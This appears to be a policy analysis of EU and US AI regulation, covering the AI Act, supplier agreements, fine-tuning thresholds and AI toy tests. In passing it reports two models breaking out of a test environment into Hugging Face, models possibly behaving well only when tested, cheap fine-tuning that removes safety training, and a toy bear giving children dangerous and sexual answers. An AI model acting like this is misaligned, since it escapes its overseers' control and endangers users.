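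According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the purpose the provider states, as it does for medical devices. In one Commission example, a public authority uses AI to send invitations to health screenings such as mammograms. The system is high-risk if it evaluates whether each person is eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside this high-risk category, subject to a condition on how the authority uses the results.

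A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four kinds of task that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
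- preparing for an assessment that Annex III covers

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates them using their personal data. A program that converts CVs into a standard layout can probably qualify, but one that ranks the applicants can't.

The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to a national authority on request. The July 2026 amendments kept the database entry but shortened it. No authority has to read the reasons before the system goes on sale, so the exemption relies heavily on providers' honesty.

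Outside assessment is also rare for systems that stay in the high-risk class. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can involve a notified body (an outside assessor), and their providers can generally avoid one by following harmonised standards. From December 2027, a firm that sells software for rejecting job applicants will check its own compliance, while the maker of software that reads medical scans needs an outside assessor. The Act's preamble justifies this partly on the grounds that outside assessors' experience is mostly in product safety. That is a fair reason to start slowly, but they won't gain experience with recruitment software if no provider has to hire them.

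### Bans and transparency duties

The Act also bans nine practices. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems intended for this purpose, and to systems for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban whatever its maker says it is for. This is much stricter than medical device law, under which a chatbot's foreseeable medical use does not make it a device.

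Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and two of them fall on providers. A system that interacts directly with people must make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious. A system that generates audio, images, video or text must put machine-readable marks in its output. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

The other duties fall on deployers. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions must tell them, for instance with a notice. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose that the content is artificial. The same goes for AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

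More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on marking and labelling, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rules help people judge what they are dealing with, but they don't make a chatbot's answers more accurate.

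### Duties of model developers

A developer that sells a model through an API has duties under the AI Act even if it never builds an application. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four basic duties and an exception for open-source models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download and modify.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
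|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and the developer gives it to authorities only when they ask. The copyright policy must include a way to recognise and respect rightsholders' refusals to have their work mined for data. The training summary follows an official template and is also meant to help rightsholders, by showing what types of content the developer used. It would be of limited use to an engineer checking whether the training images included people in wheelchairs.

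The last row of the table applies to models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The threshold is easy to check, but it measures computation rather than danger, so a developer that learns to train more efficiently could produce a more dangerous model and stay below it.

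Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Commission's list of risks includes help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

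### The code of practice

The Commission published a code of practice for model developers in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. Under it, a developer writes its own safety framework, including the criteria for how much risk it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model is released. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does not have to approve the report.

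Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. It has since accepted the separate code on labelling AI content, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026).

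A developer that refuses to sign the code still has the duties and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Signing does not give a developer a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament's research service points out.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, calls these powers significant.

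The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The previous month, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

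The AI Office has to work out for itself which of a model's many uses might be dangerous, because it doesn't have the kind of technical file that an authority recalling a forklift can start from, which covers the hazards of a stated use.

### Article 75 and the AI Office

The AI Office is the only body that enforces the rules on models. Under the amended Article 75, it is also the only body that supervises an application built on a general-purpose model if one company or corporate group developed both. Legislators wanted one body to oversee a model and the applications closely tied to it. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

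The main exception to the rule for applications built on a developer's own model covers systems related to products under any of the laws in Annex I. If a model developer sold its own scan-reading software, the AI Office would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the software. National authorities also supervise AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

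For the applications it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

Companies that build on another firm's model remain under national authorities, which are not equally ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for AI supervision, according to European Parliament figures that 高 cites. Two chatbots that behave almost identically can therefore have supervisors with very different resources.

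### State laws, consumer protection and the White House Accord

The United States has no federal law that requires a developer to show that its model is safe before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

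Amendments to New York's RAISE Act made it similar to California's law. The act sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, with a start date of 1 January 2027. Neither law lets the state block a model's release.

Consumer protection law applies to AI companies of any size. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). These powers mostly depend on what a company promised or on harm to consumers, so they are poorly suited to risks that a company has made no claims about and that have not yet hurt anyone.

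The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements for the models themselves. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting new models for government review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) suggests by its title that the accord has little legal force. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord, and notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

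Under the Accord, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due. EU law limits notified bodies' conflicts of interest, but a voluntary accord has no such legal backing. If a company publicly promised to have audits and broke that promise, the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive, which would give the Accord some indirect force.

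### What product law and model law ask

Product law requires a product to be safe for a particular use, while model law requires a developer to manage its risks. A forklift maker breaks the law if its truck is unsafe for its stated purpose, however good the maker's procedures are. A model developer in California breaks the law if it publishes no framework for managing risk, departs from its own framework or makes false statements about risk. A developer that openly accepts a high level of risk and follows its framework has probably complied. EU law is stricter because the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, but the developer still proposes how much risk is acceptable.

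The two bodies of law overlap somewhat. The requirements for Annex III systems resemble product law because they apply to a stated use. The new UN rules on automated driving have moved the other way and now also cover the carmaker's safety management. EU carmakers still need type approval, however, and there is no equivalent step for a model.

### The case for approval before release

Drug and aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell their products. Supporters of a similar rule for AI models argue mainly that it would put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator that can act only after release has to find problems itself, and it knows less about the model than the developer does. A developer that can't sell without approval has a strong incentive to produce evidence that its model is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar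 case in *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on the US system for drugs and medical devices. The argument is strongest for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't retrieve copies that others already have.

One objection to requiring approval is that a general-purpose model has no stated use for a regulator to approve, whereas a drug is for a particular condition. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists this and deep uncertainty about the harms among the reasons approval would be a weak fit if regulators applied it simplistically. A regulator could still test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, because these tests don't require a stated use. This seems workable for misuse that testers can describe in advance, but less so for loss of control, because a model might behave well if it recognises that it's being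 tested.

Speed is also a problem because developers now release new versions weeks apart, while regulators often take months to review a drug or device. A regulator could reserve full review for large jumps in capability and allow smaller updates under conditions agreed beforehand, but someone would have to decide what counts as a large jump.

A harder objection is that checking a model at release may be too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a rule about release would not have prevented it. Product law can wait until sale because a forklift prototype endangers only the people near it, but a capable model with a network connection can do damage outside the company during development.

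Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would start earlier. Frontier developers would have to assess risks and accept testing by outside evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is closer to continuous inspection with a veto than to drug approval. Amodei opposes a general pause.

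David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because established developers can pay for evaluators and absorb delays more easily than a new competitor, and a regulator would probably have to recruit many of its experts from them. But the plan is aimed at frontier developers, including Anthropic itself, so the government could block Anthropic's training too. The criticism would be stronger if the established companies also wrote the tests. The Accord that the White House chose instead has the same problem if Zuckerberg did draft it.

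A government can use national approval to keep a foreign model off its official market, but it would struggle to stop people downloading one. Amodei's plan has the same limit. This weakens the case for approval but does not remove it, since most businesses would probably avoid building on a model they could not lawfully use.

### The web assistant

The software firm in the hypothetical case has built its web assistant on another company's model and sells it to clients such as a furniture retailer. In the EU, the firm has to tell visitors that they are dealing with AI and probably has to mark the assistant's text as AI-generated. The national authority supervises the firm because a different company developed the model. That company has to document the model and, if the model is above the threshold, manage systemic risks, but nobody has to test whether the assistant answers the retailer's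 customers correctly.

If a recruitment agency became a client and wanted the assistant to question applicants and rank them, the firm would be selling a high-risk system under Annex III. The exemption for minor tasks would not apply, because ranking applicants is profiling. From December 2027 the firm would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and it would assess its own compliance.

In the US, the firm could sell the furniture assistant without federal approval. California's frontier law would not apply because the firm has not trained a frontier model. California also forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, so the firm should disclose the AI there too.

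If the model developer launched a competing assistant built on its own model, the same EU transparency rules would apply, but the AI Office in Brussels would enforce them.

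## Who must answer when a manufacturer builds in another firm's model

Product law holds the final manufacturer responsible to the authorities for parts it buys from other firms, including software. The AI Act follows the same principle but also gives some manufacturers a claim on the firm that supplied the model.

### Bought-in parts under product law

Holding the final manufacturer responsible makes practical sense. A forklift maker, for example, knows how the whole truck works and chooses its own suppliers, and authorities have one firm to contact about a problem. Under most EU product laws, an importer or distributor takes on the manufacturer's duties if it sells a product under its own brand or changes it in a way that affects its compliance. A supplier answers directly to the authorities only in particular cases, such as when it sells a safety component separately or obtains its own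 approval for a car part.

The manufacturer therefore has to control its suppliers through contracts, tests and audits. Medical device makers have the most developed procedures for software. ISO 13485, the quality management standard for devices, requires them to assess suppliers in proportion to the risk and, where applicable, get the supplier's written agreement to notify them of relevant changes in advance. The FDA made this standard the basis of its quality rules in February 2026. In the EU, notified bodies can also conduct unannounced audits at a supplier's premises.

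Another standard, IEC 62304, covers "software of unknown provenance". This means generally available software that nobody developed for a medical device, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records. A device maker may use it, but if a failure could injure someone, the maker has to:

- write down what the software must do in the device, and what hardware and other software it needs
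- record its name, manufacturer and exact version
- read any published list of known faults and judge whether one of them could contribute to harm
- work out what a failure would do to the patient, and add protection where necessary
- keep checking for updates and newly discovered faults while the device is in use

Carmakers rely more on agreements with each supplier. ISO 26262, the main standard on the safety of car electronics, requires a development interface agreement, in which the two firms settle who does each safety task and which documents they exchange. A supplier that develops a part without a particular car in mind writes down the conditions it assumed, and the carmaker checks that its car meets them. UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, also requires the carmaker to show the approval authority how it manages risks from suppliers and service providers.

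A general-purpose model fits these procedures badly. A device maker can write down what the model must do and record its version name. But no developer can publish anything close to a complete list of a neural network's faults, because its errors are not separate defects that an engineer can number and fix. A developer with very many API customers is also unlikely to divide safety tasks with one forklift maker or let in its auditors. Supplier control works best when the manufacturer can switch to a more cooperative supplier, but only a few firms train the strongest models.

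### When a firm becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act covers cases in which several firms contributed to a high-risk system. The table follows Osborne Clarke's account of the amended text. In each case, the firm in the left-hand column is the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

| What the firm does | Source of the rule | What it can mainly ask of its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market | Article 25(1) | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |
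| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | Article 25(1) | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |
| Gives an ordinary system, such as a chatbot, a high-risk purpose | Article 25(1) | Cooperation under Article 25(2), unless the supplier has ruled out such uses |
| Sells a Section A product under its own name with a high-risk safety component inside | Article 25(3) | A written agreement under Article 25(4) |
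| Builds its own high-risk system on a bought-in model | General definition of a provider | A written agreement under Article 25(4) |

A firm that only rebrands a system can contract for another party to carry out the duties. Article 25(3) also covers a safety component that a manufacturer adds to its product after the sale, so delivering the AI later as a download does not change who is responsible for it.

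A firm can become a provider without intending to. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, gives the example of someone repurposing a system for a high-risk area when it was designed for an ordinary use. A retailer that starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants would be in this position.

A manufacturer that uses an API usually gets a model rather than a finished system. It builds the system itself, so it is the system's provider from the start, while the developer remains the provider of the model. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the two providers can be different firms and that duties apply at both levels.

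The duty to cooperate in Article 25(2) applies only in the cases that Article 25(1) lists, where one firm takes over or changes another's system. A device maker that builds its own software on a bare model therefore has to rely on its written agreement with the model's supplier for cooperation.

### The duty to cooperate and the way out

When a firm takes over a system under Article 25(1), the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate closely with the new one. Until July 2026 the Act described this only in general terms, as necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The amended paragraph, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds three specific items where they are relevant:

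- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Failure modes are probably the most useful of these. For example, a developer may know from other customers that its system misreads handwritten dates, which a new provider could spend months finding out.

The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification limit similar exclusions for general-purpose systems. Such a system can itself count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote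 them.

If the provider of a general chatbot clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, its own system therefore stays out of the high-risk class, and the provider owes no help to a firm that ignores the exclusion. That seems fair to a provider that really doesn't want the business, but it could leave an inexperienced firm with all the duties and without the information it needs to meet them.

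### The written agreement

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement sets out the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments added AI models to the list of supplied items by name.

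Unlike Article 25(2), this paragraph has no exception for a supplier that forbids high-risk use. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, would read one into it. Schnurr argues that a supplier should have duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. The supplier should also be able to rule out such use in its terms, unless its conduct shows that it knew about the use and accepted it. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, duties meant for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services. An AI agent might call a search engine while running, and the search company would not know that a high-risk system was involved.

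The search engine example is a strong reason for some limit. But the wording suggests there is none, since legislators put an exception in one paragraph and left it out of the other, even when they revised both in July. CERRE published the paper in a series supported by members including Microsoft and Apple, which would benefit from a narrow reading, although Schnurr wrote in a personal capacity.

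The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because Article 25 does not oblige a developer to accept a customer. If the developer refuses to sign the agreement that Article 25(4) requires, a manufacturer that uses the model anyway breaks the developer's terms and probably Article 25(4) too, since both sides have a duty to make the agreement.

Openly released models are a harder case because Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models. Read literally, it requires a developer that lets anyone download its model to make a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it, even though the developer may never learn who those firms are. Yet if the model poses no systemic risk, the developer need not give those firms the documentation that Article 53 ordinarily requires. Schnurr's condition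 of a direct contract would avoid this odd result and seems more sensible here than the literal reading.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) subject to the same fines as breaches of the transparency rules. The new provision refers to "providers and operators". Model developers are providers under the Act, but a company that only sells labelled data may be neither a provider nor an operator, and could then break Article 25(4) without risking this fine. The duties start at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

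In Schnurr's view, the agreement entitles the manufacturer only to information it needs to meet a specific obligation under the Act, and it may ask for more the more the supplied part affects the system's risks. That would help the device maker, whose software gets nearly all its ability from the model. The protection of trade secrets is less clear. Article 25(5) protects them in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, possibly because of a drafting error, and the Act's preamble calls for such protection instead.

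Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show its most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party, which would check it without passing it on. Article 25 doesn't currently let a supplier meet its duty by informing an authority instead of the manufacturer. The US already has a similar procedure for medical devices. A supplier can place confidential details in a master file at the FDA and authorise a device maker to refer to it, so the agency can review the details without the device maker seeing them. A model developer could probably use the same route for its training data.

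Many manufacturers also access a model through a cloud company, so they have no contract with the developer, which knows the most about it. The wording of Article 25(4) suggests that a manufacturer needs a separate agreement with each supplier. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the manufacturer deals with the cloud company and the cloud company gets what it needs from the developer. A chain is far easier to set up, but the Act specifies little about what the developer owes the cloud company, so the information could fail to reach the manufacturer.

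The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, according to its classification draft. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms.

### The documents that model developers must supply

Article 53 already applies, and it doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer's system is high-risk. A developer must give firms that intend to build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. An annex to the Act, Annex XII, sets the minimum content:

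- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system that can use it, and the acceptable use policy
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means of integration
- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation

This is roughly what an engineer needs to connect the model. The annex doesn't expressly require the test results, error rates for different groups of people or list of failure modes that a safety case needs. Signatories of the code of practice for model developers also promise to answer further requests from these firms, normally within 14 days.

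The duty covers only general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only locates people in camera images falls outside the definition, even if a forklift depends on it.

A manufacturer can also inherit the developer's duties by accident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a firm becomes a model's provider if it builds the model into a system that it sells in the EU when the developer has explicitly excluded that market. The firm would then have to publish a summary of training data that it has never seen. Manufacturers that use models from outside the EU therefore have reason to check the licence for such an exclusion.

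### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

Manufacturers often fine-tune a bought-in model by training it further on their own examples. The AI Act doesn't specify how much further training makes the manufacturer the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the manufacturer becomes one if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

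Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply if the firm can't know or estimate the original model's training compute. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Few manufacturers will come close. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text or image that a model processes. Suppose that the device maker adapts a model with 70 billion parameters, which the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

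- Original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴.
- Fine-tuning on 100,000 scans and reports of 2,000 tokens each, five times over: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The device maker is 5,000 times below the threshold, and about 80 times below even the fixed threshold for ordinary models. According to the European Commission, a firm that exceeds the threshold mainly has to document its own modification rather than the whole model.

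The threshold spares small firms from duties they could not meet, but it is a poor measure of how far fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety training, though less.

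This changes little for a manufacturer, because it answers for its finished system whether or not it counts as the model's provider. The gap is more serious when a specialist firm fine-tunes a model for radiology and sells the result to device makers. If the firm stays under the threshold, Article 53 doesn't require it to document its changes, so a device maker would have to get that information through the written agreement.

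### What developers allow in their terms

The published terms of the large developers differ a lot on medical and safety-critical use.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including medicine and "product safety components". They also forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Software that points out signs of disease to a doctor could meet these conditions, but a forklift that brakes by itself probably couldn't, because nobody can review the decision to brake before it acts.

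Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 allows medical uses, but in consumer services a qualified professional must review the output before it reaches the consumer, and the company must disclose its use of AI. These conditions don't apply between businesses, so a company that supplies hospitals has more freedom than one that offers a health app to consumers. The policy has no separate rule for safety components.

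In 2025, Google's Gemini API had the strictest terms, which ruled out clinical practice and any use that needs clearance or approval from a medical device regulator. Google Cloud's general terms exclude activities in which a failure could be expected to cause death or injury, which would rule out the forklift. But Google also publishes MedGemma, a downloadable model for medical developers, whose terms permit clinical use if the firm obtains the required regulatory authorisation.

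Under Article 25(2), a term that requires human review probably doesn't clearly exclude high-risk use. A scan reader is high-risk whether or not a doctor checks its output, so terms that allow it with a doctor's review allow a high-risk use. Of these terms, only Google's medical clause comes close to ruling out a whole high-risk category. Developers that want to rely on the exception will probably have to rewrite their terms before December 2027 and make sure their sales teams don't contradict the new terms.

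### Forklifts and cars under Section B

Article 25 of the EU AI Act probably does not apply to forklift makers or carmakers. For high-risk AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I, Article 2(2) lists the only provisions that apply, and Article 25 is not among them. Article 25(3), which makes a manufacturer the provider, also covers only Section A products.

The text fairly strongly supports the narrow reading, because the agreement exists to help the provider comply with the AI Act, and a forklift maker has almost nothing in the Act left to comply with. The case for a broader reading is that Article 25(4) refers to any high-risk AI system, and a forklift's detector keeps that label in Section B. Schnurr also describes the duty as one that suppliers owe to providers of high-risk systems in general. Published accounts of the July transfer of machinery have focused on the duties that manufacturers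 escape, and the loss of this claim on suppliers seems to have had little attention.

The new machinery rules may not restore the model developer's duty to cooperate. The European Union's list of AI Act articles that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation omits Article 25. The Commission can also add only health and safety requirements, which bind the maker of the machine. Rules modelled on the quality management article could require a forklift maker to control its suppliers more closely, but they would not require a model developer to cooperate.

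Both manufacturers should still receive the Article 53 documents, because Article 2(2) limits the rules on AI systems and Article 53 is a rule on models. Whether they get anything more depends on their bargaining power. A large carmaker can probably negotiate for test results and a model version that won't change, but a mid-sized forklift maker will have more trouble, although it will eventually need much the same evidence as a device maker.

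Device makers could end up in the same position. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to move medical devices to Section B would remove their rights under Article 25 along with their duties under the AI Act. The debate has mostly been about protecting patients, but the change could also hurt device makers that depend on outside models.

### What a manufacturer can check through an API

Even if the developer cooperates only as far as it must, the manufacturer can learn a good deal by sending the model test cases, because it sees every input and answer.

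| Requirement | What the manufacturer can find out itself | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | How the finished system fails in its own tests | Risks that the developer has already found, and its countermeasures |
| Data quality | The quality of its own test and fine-tuning data | The make-up of the original training data, and known gaps |
| Accuracy | Error rates on its own cases, by group of people | Whether the model saw those cases in training |
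| Robustness and security | Reactions to the noise and attacks that it tries | Known weaknesses, and the protection of the servers |
| Logs | Its own requests and the answers | Records on the developer's side |

Test results for the accuracy row can be misleading. If a device maker tests a model on a public collection of chest X-rays, the model may have trained on the same images and their diagnoses, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. The maker can avoid this by testing on newly collected images that have never been online, which takes longer and costs more.

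A device maker that builds in another firm's general-purpose model may be unable to meet the AI Act's data quality requirements. A developer that trained its model on much of the internet did not choose the data for a medical use such as reading lung scans, so the data may not be representative in the way the Act requires. It is unclear whether this requirement covers the original training data or only the data the device maker adds. If it covers both, hardly any system built on a general-purpose model could comply in full.

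The same request can also produce different answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open model, using settings that should make it give the same answer each time, and got 80 different texts. The answers varied because servers group requests from many users, which slightly changes the arithmetic. A device maker therefore has to run each scan several times and report how often the finding changes, while a regulator used to ordinary software might expect one answer.

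A manufacturer can't easily confirm which model it is using. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the answers of 31 commercial API services with those of the Llama models they claimed to offer. Eleven services gave a measurably different pattern of answers, for instance because a company had compressed the model to save money. This comparison was possible only because Meta had published the original models. Closed models have no such outside reference, so a manufacturer can repeat its own tests periodically to look for changes, but it has to rely on the developer to identify the version.

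Logs have a similar limit. A provider must keep the logs under its control, but as Schnurr notes, it typically has no access to those on the supplier's side of an API. The device maker can record each scan, the wording of its request, the time and the answer. If a patient is harmed, these records will show what the model answered but not, for example, whether the developer's filter altered the request before it reached the model.

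A downloaded model avoids several of these problems because the manufacturer can freeze it, control the arithmetic and keep complete records. But the original training data remains just as hidden, and the strongest models usually cannot be downloaded.

### The four firms

The device maker has the best legal position of the four, at least from August 2028. It can require a written agreement from any developer that accepts it as a customer, and it should ask for known failure modes, the developer's medical test results, a fixed version and a contact for urgent questions. Device law already requires it to treat the model as software of unknown provenance, so it needs much of this now. If the developer's terms rule out regulated devices, a downloadable medical model is probably the realistic alternative, even if it reads scans slightly less well.

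The forklift maker could avoid the problem by buying its detector from a specialist that sells it as a safety component. The specialist would then be a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation, with its own technical file and declaration of conformity. The forklift maker would still answer for the truck, but it would have a supplier that is used to producing evidence. If it instead used a general-purpose model through an API, it would have the Article 53 documents, its own tests and whatever the contract provides.

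The carmaker needs little from the developer for a voice assistant that only finds radio stations. For the driving function, it could ask for a development interface agreement like those it signs with brake suppliers. A developer that wants to sell to the car industry may accept one, and would need staff who know how to write a safety case. If the developer refuses, the carmaker could license a copy of the model and do the safety work itself, though it would still know little about the training data.

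For its furniture assistant, the software firm has the Article 53 documents and needs no written agreement with the model developer. From December 2027, it needs one for a version that ranks job applicants. The firm is also a supplier. If the furniture retailer, without telling the firm, starts using the ordinary assistant to rank applicants for jobs in its shops, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm must then give it documentation, information about failure modes and technical access, unless the firm has clearly ruled out such uses. An exclusion in its terms would probably not protect the firm if its own brochure suggested trying the assistant on job applications.

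## General-purpose models tested in toys, robots and cars

When a product with a built-in model misbehaves, the fault can lie in the model, in the integration (the instructions, filters and memory the manufacturer adds to it), or in the rest of the product, such as the microphone or the stated age range. Toys provide the most public evidence, because anyone can buy one and talk to it.

### The talking teddy bear

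FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. In autumn 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys, including Kumma. One could not keep an internet connection. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests of the other three: Kumma, a small wheeled robot called Miko 3, and Grok, a plush rocket from the company Curio that is unrelated to xAI's chatbot.

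The researchers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They often set the user's age to five on the robot and the rocket. Kumma had no age setting.

In short exchanges, all three toys mostly deflected questions about sex, drugs and violence. But Kumma, running its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, described where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. Miko 3 said where matches and plastic bags were likely to be, and Curio's rocket did so only for plastic bags. In long conversations, Kumma's answers became sexually explicit and introduced ideas the researchers had not mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025, before the tests, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

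Kumma's owners could also choose a different model through a web page. The bear gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Models from two developers gave unsuitable answers in the same bear, which suggests that much of the fault lay in FoloToy's integration. The other two toys also seem to have relied at least partly on OpenAI's technology, and they did better.

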